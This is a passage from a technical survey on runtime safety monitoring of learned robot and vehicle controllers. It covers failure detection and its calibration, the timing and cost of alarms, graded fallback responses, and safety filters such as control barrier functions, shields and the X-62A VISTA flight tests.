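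A common remedy is to treat each run as one data point. Ward and colleagues smooth the score over time and keep only its highest value in each recording. The method then assumes that whole recordings are exchangeable, without assuming the same of the moments within them. Each recording provides only one score, so calibration needs many recordings. Ward and colleagues had seven normal recordings for each calibration, and with seven scores the rank formula cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 8.

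The system's own behaviour can also invalidate a threshold. Li and colleagues set a threshold that disagreement between reworded instructions should exceed at 10 per cent of planning steps in successful runs. On other tasks from the same set, disagreement exceeded it at 15.6 per cent of steps. When they let the controller plan more often whenever disagreement was high, the rate rose to 33.3 per cent, because each high score led to more measurements in the same difficult situation. *SentryVLA* has a similar problem when a robot chooses among several candidate actions. Its guarantee applies to one sampled candidate, but not to the candidate the robot selects or to all the actions in a run.

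### Calibration under new conditions

The false-alarm guarantee from conformal calibration assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, but an OOD detector is meant for data that do not. If smoke raises the score and triggers an alarm, the alarm is correct and the guarantee is not needed. Harmless changes are a problem because they can raise the score too. Li and colleagues calibrated a threshold on one set of simulated tasks and used it on another with roughly twice the typical disagreement. Scores exceeded the 10 per cent threshold at 39 per cent of planning steps, and half of all runs triggered an escalation.

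Developers can allow for a limited shift between the calibration and operating distributions by raising the threshold. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that enlarges the conformal margins according to a bound on that shift. One measure of the shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.05, a threshold calibrated for 5 per cent false alarms produces at most 10 per cent after the shift. But someone has to supply the bound, and there is no obvious way to do so for a condition nobody has thought of.

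Another option is to calibrate on a wider range of conditions. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, started from SAFE, a detector that predicts task failure from a robot controller's internal features. To its training and calibration data they added runs with distracting objects, different backgrounds and reworded instructions. They then tested it on real robots in more strongly altered conditions, including new objects and lighting. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, and averaged it over a range of thresholds. A detector that raises an alarm on every run provides a useful comparison:

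| Robot controller | SAFE | With altered runs added | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The added runs helped both controllers, but for π₀ the detector still scored lower than an alarm that is always on. Such an alarm scores well here because most test runs failed, but it would be useless in practice. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail in conditions unlike the added ones.

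### Detection rates and lead times on robots

Ward and colleagues compared several scores on the cable-handling robot. They trained on 83 normal recordings and tested on seven normal ones and nine in which the robot failed, mostly by dropping the cable. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent and averaged the results over 32 random divisions of the normal recordings:

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
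|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 95% | 12% |
| World model's prediction error | 88% | 12% |
| Distance to the nearest normal example | 55% | 19% |
| Reconstruction error | 46% | 19% |

The world model's advantage over the last two scores is large, but another learned method, which estimates how probable an observation is, detected 91 per cent. There were only nine failures, so each accounts for 11 percentage points of the detection rate. A technician operated the robot remotely, so the experiment did not test a learned controller. The detection rate does not show how early the alarm came, because an alarm at any point in the recording counts, even after the cable has fallen. In one example, however, the uncertainty rose quickly while the grippers still held the cable.

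In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and timing of failure alarms for learned controllers. Their own monitor learned from successful and failed runs. One part estimates the risk from the current image, and the other predicts the risk after the robot carries out its proposed actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold. The table shows results for two controllers on the same ten simulated tasks, averaged over thresholds meant to allow between 5 and 25 per cent false alarms. The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the three combined measures in the paper. Alarm time is given as a fraction of the run, with a missed failure counted as 1.

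| Controller | Monitor | Based on | Failures detected | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | RND | Unfamiliar images | 67% | 24% | 0.60 |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions | 69% | 7% | 0.81 |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | Learned failure risk | 81% | 27% | 0.33 |
| π₀ | Diff-DAgger | Uncertain actions | 99% | 93% | 0.16 |
| π₀ | RND | Unfamiliar images | 84% | 9% | 0.41 |
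| π₀ | ReAP | Learned failure risk | 78% | 5% | 0.40 |

Diff-DAgger gave the earliest warnings for π₀ because it raised an alarm on almost every run, successful or not. FIPER was much more selective with OpenVLA but often warned late or not at all. ReAP detected more of OpenVLA's failures, and detected them earlier, but also raised false alarms on about a quarter of successful runs. Its two thresholds may contribute to that rate, since each allows 15 per cent false alarms and together they can allow up to 30. Whether the better detection justifies the false alarms depends on how common failures are and how disruptive an alarm is.

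On a real robot, the same monitor had a *balanced accuracy* of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without acting on them, so the experiment does not show how many failures a timely intervention would have prevented. Even an alarm early in the run may come too late for the robot to recover.

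Seligmann and colleagues' results suggest that no single score suits every task. They ran about 80 trials of each controller on each of six real tasks and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a task with blocks that required high precision, the area for one controller was 0.95 using the consistency of successive plans and 0.73 using the Mahalanobis distance. On a long task with a drawer and another controller, it was 0.83 using consistency and 0.90 using distance. An alarm triggered by either score achieved 0.81 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task. The combination avoided the worst result on each task, but on the block task it was clearly worse than consistency alone.

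### A hidden clue in the length of a run

Some impressive detection results may come from a flaw in the test. In many simulated tasks, a successful run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues until time runs out. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, successful runs had a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28. Longer runs tend to have a higher maximum score simply because they contain more scores.

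They measured this effect with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Over whole runs, disagreement after small random changes inside the network had an AUROC of 1.00, but so did the number of steps, which is known only at the end. Over the first five steps, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.54, indistinguishable from chance. With only 14 failures, the experiment could not have revealed a modest early signal.

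A second experiment placed an extra mug in the scene and produced 51 failures in 500 runs. Li and colleagues compared only runs that were still in progress at the same step, which removed run length as a clue. Disagreement between reworded instructions predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first step. Altering the camera image produced four times as much disagreement, but this predicted failure no better than chance during the first seven steps. Changes inside the network and the consistency of successive actions reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79 by about step 12, when less time remained to intervene. The early signal from rewording was better than chance but weak, and using it to detect 80 per cent of failures from the first five steps would have raised false alarms on 67.5 per cent of successful runs.

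Li and colleagues did not check whether other published detectors benefit from the same clue. Ward and colleagues' method could benefit from it, because it uses the highest score in each recording and the recordings last between 18 seconds and 3 minutes.

### When detection cannot be learned

Some limits remain however good the score is. In the usual theoretical model, a learner receives samples of normal inputs only, but must learn to separate normal inputs from those of a second distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a necessary condition for this and use it to prove that in several settings no algorithm can succeed. They add that the conditions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in some practical cases.

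The most obvious obstacle is that different conditions can produce overlapping inputs. If clean roads and roads with diesel on them produce the same images equally often, any detector based on those images raises alarms at the same rate on both. More generally, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate by more than the total variation distance between the two input distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects at most 35 per cent of OOD inputs.

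Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even if the normal and out-of-distribution data come from distributions that do not overlap. Suppose the normal data include rain at 2 and 4 millimetres per hour but no example at 3. Rain at 3 may be normal and merely absent from the sample, or it may be out-of-distribution, and the sample would be the same in either case. More data make the gaps smaller, but any finite sample leaves infinitely many possibilities open.

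Further assumptions can make detection learnable. In the table, a fixed sample size means developers could calculate in advance how many examples they need for a given accuracy.

| Assumption about normal and OOD inputs | Learnable? | With a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A minimum distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
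| They do not overlap, and one distribution has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the normal region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes | No |

If every OOD input is more than a minimum distance τ from every training example, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an OOD input. With enough examples, it also accepts nearly all normal inputs. But the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, like the number of cells in a coverage grid. Developers also have to know τ, which for a camera network they usually don't.

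Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between normal and OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs are hard to detect partly because this separation is small. Developers can sometimes widen it by adding a sensor. For example, they could measure wheel slip, which under hard braking differs between a clean road and one with diesel on it.

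## When to intervene

An alarm helps only if the machine can still do something about the problem and doing it is better than carrying on. Physics and the time left determine what the machine can still do. Whether it should act depends on how many alarms are false and on the drawbacks of each response.

### The recoverable set

The braking car is in its safe set as long as it stays at least 1 metre from the vehicle ahead. If the alarm sounds at the boundary of this set, when the gap is exactly 1 metre and the car's speed is 20 metres per second, the car hits the vehicle 0.05 seconds later, before its brakes can take effect.

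The alarm therefore has to sound at or before the boundary of a smaller set, the *recoverable set*, which contains the states from which a given fallback can still keep the system inside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) in *The Safety Filter*, instead call the states that break no requirement the "constraint set" and the recoverable states the "safe set".

If the fallback is full braking, the car's stopping distance is

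v·t + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the delay between the alarm and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. A cautious engineer might assume 6 metres per second squared on a dry road and 3 on a wet road with worn tyres, slightly less than the car can achieve. At 20 metres per second with a half-second delay, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act. It then needs another 33 metres on the dry road or 67 on the wet one.

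| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet with worn tyres |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 26 m | 45 m |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 77 m |
| 25 m/s | 65 m | 117 m |

At 20 metres per second, the smallest gap in the recoverable set, including the required metre, is 44 metres on the dry road and 78 metres on the wet one. A car travelling at that speed 60 metres from a stationary vehicle is therefore inside the set only on the dry road. No term in the formula depends on the learned controller, so rain shrinks the set even if that controller behaves perfectly. At 25 metres per second on the wet road, the stopping distance exceeds the 100 metres at which the camera detects a stationary vehicle, so the car can be outside the recoverable set before the camera detects it.

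In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) simulated a half-metre model car driving through 2,000 scenes of crossing traffic, using a planner that was programmed rather than learned. In 309 scenes, the car crashed even though braking at some point after the start could have prevented the crash. With the same planner, cutting tyre friction by a quarter raised the number of such crashes to 402. Delaying every measurement by 0.1 seconds instead raised it to 969.

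Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RESCUE*, using simulated robot arms with learned controllers. They saved the complete state every few steps, then returned to each saved state of a failed run and tried different continuations. They counted a state as recoverable if the robot would succeed from it at least about half the time. Of 66 failed runs by one controller, 14 contained a recoverable state if the controller simply carried on. The number rose to 33 if the robot first followed a short script in which it paused, released any object it held and drew back its arm. In 32 runs, no saved state was recoverable with either response. With a deliberately weakened controller, the script reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 to 41 out of 87.

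### How much time is left

As long as the car keeps its speed, the time left for a decision is the distance to the boundary of the recoverable set divided by that speed. At 20 metres per second:

| Gap to a stationary vehicle | Time left, dry | Time left, wet with worn tyres |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12.8 s | 11.1 s |
| 100 m | 2.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 60 m | 0.8 s | None |

An action filter, which adjusts each command before it reaches the brakes, works within milliseconds and could help wherever any time is left. A fallback controller can take over almost as quickly, but it can succeed only if the state is still recoverable. A person needs seconds to minutes, so could help only in the first row, and the camera doesn't detect the vehicle until the gap is 100 metres. The braking car can therefore request human help with predictable problems, such as heavy rain further along the route, but not with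 a stationary lorry.

Alarms often miss such deadlines. Chahine and colleagues defined a timely alarm as one at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking could prevent the crash. Fifteen detectors based on distances, speeds and predicted paths together gave timely warning of 47 per cent of the 309 crashes. A signal from inside the planner, which measures how hard the planner must work to avoid each obstacle, gave timely warning of 69 per cent. In 78 crashes neither was timely, although an alarm sounded in all of them. The best alarm there came a median of 0.05 seconds after the last chance to brake.

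A supervisor that intervenes too readily makes the machine useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A supervisor that waits until the machine reaches the exact boundary gives the controller the most freedom but leaves no margin for errors in the measured speed, gap or grip.

The designers of Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls fighter jets out of dives, used an experiment to choose when it should take over. They defined the time available as zero when a recovery would only just clear the ground. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an attentive pilot would already have acted.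 In May 2016, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and his F-16 dived more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds. His instructor ordered him by radio to recover. The third order came just as Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### How few alarms are real

Suppose the braking car leaves its ODD in 1 of every 10,000 one-second intervals. A detector catches 95 per cent of these exits and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal intervals. In a million intervals, or about 278 hours of driving:

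| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **10,094** | **989,906** | **1,000,000** |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 per cent) are real. A false alarm occurs about every 100 seconds, and an exit about every three hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real.

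*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about warnings to human drivers, who dislike false alarms. Test results can hide the problem because failures are usually far more common in test sets than in normal operation. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of software agents, 87 per cent of the test runs failed and at least 97 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

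*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its best monitor for UniAD, a learned driving network, caught half of the plans that would bring the car within a metre of another road user, and that 63 per cent of its alarms were correct. About 8 per cent of the plans in the data were dangerous in this sense, which implies that the monitor wrongly flagged about 2.6 per cent of the other plans. If only 1 plan in 10,000 were dangerous and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 500 would be correct.

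Waiting for a second alarm is one way to raise this share. If the detector's errors in successive intervals were independent, two alarms in a row would indicate a real exit 47 per cent of the time. But a harmless shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next, and the car travels another 20 metres during the wait. An alarm from a different kind of sensor would be stronger evidence than a second one from the same detector, and might come sooner.

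### Comparing the alarm with the cost of acting

A low share of real alarms doesn't mean that the car should ignore them. Let P be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of intervening once, and L the harm that the intervention prevents if the alarm is real. Acting is worthwhile on average when P × L is greater than C, or

P > C/L.

With P at 0.94 per cent, the harm prevented must be at least 106 times the cost of the response. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, writes the same condition in terms of the detector's properties:

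H/F > C/(L − C) × (1 − s)/s.

Here H is the share of events detected, F the false-alarm rate and s the share of intervals with an event. The braking detector has an H/F of 95. If exits became ten times rarer, it would justify only responses whose benefit, L, was more than about 1,050 times their burden, C. If L were more than about 200,000 times C, the car should keep the precaution in force all the time, because even the 5 exits among the 989,906 intervals without an alarm would justify it.

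Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied this kind of rule to robots. In their model, an alarm stops the robot and starts the task again. They set the cost of one reset at 1 and the cost of the time for a typical successful run at 0.1. One simple monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has stopped moving, caught 88 per cent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saved time worth 0.09, while each false alarm cost 1.24, including the repeated attempt. Since 13.7 per cent of runs failed, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor would pay for itself was

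(0.137 / 0.863) × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1 per cent.

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, so never intervening would have been better. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs, depending on the controller. These limits are so strict because every failure in the experiment was a robot that ran out of time. A failure that injured someone would make L far larger and could justify many more false alarms.

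The average cost may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Stephenson considers a hazard that strikes on 1 day in 30, with protection that costs a tenth of the loss. A false-alarm rate of 8 per cent gives the lowest average loss, but the best rate for a user who wants to limit the worst 1 per cent of months is 23 per cent. An operator that could not survive one catastrophic accident has a similar reason to accept more alarms than the simple rule recommends.

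On the other hand, false alarms can do harm that is missed when each alarm is considered separately. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and then it would prevent no crashes. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than a false alarm because people can usually take the stairs.

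### Slowing down or stopping

A full stop in response to a false alarm can be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations, by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. The researchers judged this response unsafe under the assumptions of that earlier work. For some robots, even standing still is dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives examples of a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object.

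In this example, which uses invented figures, the braking car can either slow to 15 metres per second or stop in its lane when an alarm sounds. The last two columns show the average net benefit per alarm.

| Response | Cost each time | Harm prevented if the alarm is real | Net benefit if 0.94% of alarms are real | Net benefit if 10% are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
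| Slow down | €10 | €5,000 | €37 | €490 |
| Stop in lane | €200 | €9,000 | −€115 | €700 |

When fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, the car should slow down rather than stop, even though stopping prevents more harm. If stopping were the only option, it would be worthwhile once P reached 2.2 per cent. Because the car can also slow down, it should stop only if P is above about 4.8 per cent. Above that point, the extra €4,000 of harm that stopping prevents when an alarm is real justifies its extra cost of €190.

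This is an example of the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, given the current evidence. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to weather warnings. It notes that a good rule brings more benefit when there are more actions to choose from. It also describes the losses as the hardest part to estimate, which is probably true for cars as well.

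Slowing down also enlarges the recoverable set. On the wet road, the car needs 45 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, almost the same distance as from 20 metres per second on the dry road. The lower speed restores most of the margin that the rain removed and gives the car time to collect more evidence. But slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second at 1 metre per second squared takes 5 seconds and 88 metres, so it is useful as a precaution and cannot replace emergency braking when a vehicle is already close.

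The robot experiments also give limited support for a milder response. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the same alarms to trigger the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost compared with never intervening fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But for the two full-strength controllers, they could not show that any monitor was better than no intervention.

### Graded responses

These results favour strengthening the response as the evidence or the danger grows. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and AI, proposes restricting the permitted actions after a clear breach of a threshold, switching to a conservative controller if breaches persist, and requiring human authorisation if the risk stays high. That order suits a warehouse or a supply chain better than a car, which may have to stop long before anyone could authorise anything. *A Formally Verified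 Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses five modes for a vehicle with faults, chosen partly according to which functions still work: nominal, detour, comfort stop, safe stop and emergency stop.

A response can also increase continuously. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on a modified F-16 with a human pilot as the supervised controller. Their software combines the pilot's command u_p with the command u_b of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

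u = (1 − λ)·u_p + λ·u_b, with λ = e^(−βh).

The software obtains h by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the present state and finding the smallest remaining margin. At the boundary of the recoverable set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. The constant β determines how early the backup begins to take over. With a β of 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup would contribute 5 per cent of the command at a margin of 300 feet and 37 per cent at 100 feet. The team completed 14 tests in September 2024, and in some of them the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits. A lag in its response caused it to exceed a g-force limit, but only by fractions of a g. The pilot kept partial control near the limits and felt no abrupt switch.

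The main objection to graded responses is that every added mode needs its own validation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a degraded mode must have an explicit capability boundary and that developers shouldn't treat it as normal operation with lower performance. A car that drives at 15 metres per second in traffic moving at 25 will meet impatient drivers and frequent overtaking, conditions that may be rare in its training data. Brettin and colleagues discuss proposals to give each degraded mode its own restricted ODD, or to divide the ODD into many small ones. Either approach makes the boundaries clearer but gives developers more of them to test and monitor.

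The transitions between modes also need checking, because a switch can fail even if both modes work. Two modes have 2 possible switches between them, while five have up to 20. A formal proof can rule out some errors in the switching logic, but it does not show that the car drives safely in each mode. There is also little evidence about rarely used modes. If a mode accounts for 1 per cent of the failure-free distance, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100 times as high as the bound for the car as a whole.

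This objection applies strongly to a long series of specialised modes, but much less to a lower speed limit. The braking developers have already tested at 15 metres per second, and a slower car stops in a shorter distance on the same road. They would mainly need new evidence about how other drivers react. But a comfort stop that searches for a lay-by needs perception and planning that may fail in the same rain that triggered the alarm. A developer should probably add a mode only if it prevents substantially more harm than the existing ones and can be validated without relying on the component whose failure it is meant to handle.

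## Constraining the controller's actions

A lower speed limit restricts the learned controller at all times, even when its proposed actions are harmless. A *safety filter* instead checks each action and changes it only as much as necessary to keep the system in its recoverable set. Most actions pass through unchanged, so the machine can keep working close to a limit where a cruder supervisor would have stopped it.

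### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the states the filter accepts and negative elsewhere. It resembles the barrier function B that served as a certificate for the braking car, but engineers use it differently. To certify a controller, they prove that its actions always satisfy the barrier condition. A filter instead enforces the condition in every control cycle, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. It accepts an action u only if

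dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt depends on u, and α is the same kind of function as in the certificate, so h may shrink less and less quickly as it approaches zero. For h to qualify as a CBF, at least one available action must satisfy the condition in every accepted state.

From the actions that pass, the filter chooses the one closest to the controller's proposal u_c:

minimise ‖u − u_c‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

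If the proposal satisfies the condition, the solution is the proposal itself. As Hsu and colleagues explain, the condition is linear in the action u for any machine whose rate of change depends linearly on u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every cycle.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall at position 10 metres and its action is its speed u. The margin is h = 10 − x, where x is the robot's position, so dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(10 − x), which limits the robot's speed to half the remaining distance per second. The last column shows the filter's output when the controller always proposes 2 metres per second.

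| Position | Distance left | Highest permitted speed | Filtered speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 6 m | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 8 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 9 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

If the controller proposed 3 metres per second from position 4 onwards, the distance left after t seconds would be 6e^(−0.5t) metres. It would fall to 0.8 metres after four seconds but never reach zero. A constant larger than 0.5 lets the robot approach faster and slow down later. A constant of 2 would permit 12 metres per second at position 4.

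The calculation assumes that the filter updates the speed continuously. If it updated only every three seconds, a robot travelling at 3 metres per second from position 4 would cover 9 metres before the next update and hit the wall. With a constant of 0.5, the interval between updates must not exceed two seconds.

For the braking car on a dry road, engineers can use the earlier certificate B = d − 1 − v²/14 as the barrier function. With α(B) = 0.5B, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 7(1 − 0.5B/v). At 20 metres per second:

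| Gap to a stationary vehicle | Minimum deceleration |
|---|---|
| 70 m | None |
| 60 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 50 m | 3.4 m/s² |
| 40 m | 5.2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 6.9 m/s² |

If the learned controller already brakes harder than the filter requires, the filter changes nothing. A filter that switched to full braking at the last possible moment would not act until the gap had shrunk to 29.6 metres.

### Predictive filters and reachability

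Engineers have no general method for finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine. A *predictive filter* avoids this search by simulating the machine's future behavior in every cycle. The simplest version simulates one cycle of the proposed action, followed by a fallback such as full braking. If the simulated machine comes to rest without breaking a requirement, the filter accepts the action.

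Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the controller proposes not to brake for the next 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 2 metres. The car would then need a gap of 29.6 metres, which is 28.6 metres for full braking plus the 1-metre margin. If the gap is 33 metres now, 31 metres would remain, so the filter accepts the proposal. If the gap is 31 metres now, only 29 would remain, so the filter brakes instead. The filter can always brake in time because it accepted the previous action only after checking that full braking would still work afterwards.

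More elaborate predictive filters search for a series of actions that ends in a state known to be safe and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the controller proposed. They treat obstacles as larger than they are to allow for disturbances. The search can take a lot of computation. Hsu and colleagues also point out that a poor fallback makes any such filter intervene more often.

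Reachability-based filters do most of the work in advance. They calculate a value V for every state from

V(x) = min{g(x), max_u min_d V(x⁺)},

where g(x) is the present margin to a violation, d is a disturbance and x⁺ is the next state. V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible against the worst disturbances. The filter accepts every action whose worst-case next state has V at or above zero, so it never rejects an action unless accepting it could make a violation unavoidable. But the calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, at the price of the guarantee.

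### Shields for discrete actions

When a controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as "wait", "turn" or "advance one cell", researchers usually call the filter a *shield*. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state of a model. The software then gives the controller a yes-or-no mask that limits its choice to the permitted actions.

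A classical shield blocks any action after which the machine could no longer be guaranteed to avoid a bad state. It guarantees safety within the model and never interferes with a controller that is already safe. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that it may block most actions if nearly all of them carry a tiny risk. A shield could instead allow a small added risk at each step, but these risks accumulate. If every step adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash, the chance over 1,000 steps is 63 per cent.

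Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee an overall risk limit and never override a controller that already meets it. In their proof, a robot enters corridor A or corridor B with equal probability, and each corridor offers a safe action and one that certainly causes a crash. The limit on the overall probability of a crash is 50 per cent. A controller that takes the dangerous action in only one corridor meets this limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes. If the controller chooses the dangerous action in A, the shield cannot observe what the controller would have done in B, so it must risk either blocking a controller that meets the limit or permitting one that does not.

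The shield therefore needs an assumption about the path the robot did not take. In the experiments, shields built on worst-case assumptions permitted the same actions as classical shields, while those built on best-case assumptions blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave weaker guarantees. Heck and colleagues also built shields that keep the full guarantee and become more permissive as they process more recorded histories, but they can require a lot of data.

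### The VISTA flight tests

Singletary and colleagues combined a barrier function with prediction in a filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. They believe this was the first use of such a filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre. It simulates the backup and finds h, the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. As h falls to zero, the backup's share of the command, λ, rises from near 0 to 1.

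The team chose blending because finding the "closest safe action" requires the gradient of h, meaning how the smallest margin would change with each state variable. Calculating that gradient takes too much computation for a simulated manoeuvre with eight state variables. The drawback is that blending starts to alter the pilot's command before safety strictly requires it.

The fourteen tests took five flights at Edwards Air Force Base and covered three kinds of limit, separately and in combination:

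| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Kept |
| Geofence | A vertical boundary in the airspace | Kept |

In one geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and the filter banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but λ stayed close to 1 and the aircraft held its course. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to violate a combination of all three kinds of limit.

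The excess load occurred because the filter capped the commanded load at 4 g but did not use a barrier function for the actual load. The aircraft's response overshot the command in a way that the simplified model did not include. Singletary and colleagues suggest a lower cap or a better model. Near the altitude floor, λ fluctuated and the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor, so it was somewhat more cautious than necessary.

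In these flights, the filter supervised a human pilot, not a learned controller. The formula does not depend on where the command comes from, and a pilot who is trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But a network might produce commands no pilot would, such as reversals many times a second. Also, even if the tests were independent and equally difficult, fourteen successes would show only with 95 per cent confidence that the filter fails in fewer than about one test in five.

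### Does the controller's quality still matter?

Hobbs and colleagues state that a verified filter keeps the whole system safe "regardless of the chosen primary controller", which would let developers retrain the network every week without revising the safety case. The statement is a theorem about a model, so it applies to a real machine only if the model is accurate, the state estimate is good enough and the actuators are strong enough.

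**The model.** A filter can allow for model error by adding a margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the condition

h(x̂⁺) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x),

where x̂⁺ is the next state according to the model, c is the margin and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot near the wall updates its speed ten times a second, with γ = 0.05, and the model may misjudge its position by up to 3 centimetres per update. With c = 0.03 metres, the highest permitted speed at position 4 falls from 3 to 2.7 metres per second. At position 9.4 it is zero, so even if the model is exactly right, the robot never gets closer than 60 centimetres to the wall.

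A safety filter without a margin for model error can fail. In a quadrotor simulation in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), standard CBF filters with an inaccurate model let the aircraft hit an obstacle. Filters that adapted to the error prevented the collision but made the flight path oscillate, because the filter and the adaptive controller corrected the same motion in different ways. A filter that adjusted the planned path before the controller followed it avoided both the collision and the oscillation.

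**The state estimate.** If the robot believes it is 1 metre further from the wall than it is, the filter will let it drive into the wall. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, measured this effect on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. They ran 1,000 flights past an obstacle for each filter and error level:

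| Filter | Collisions, small errors | Collisions, large errors | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard CBF | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| CBF with an adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| One action safe in all possible states | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
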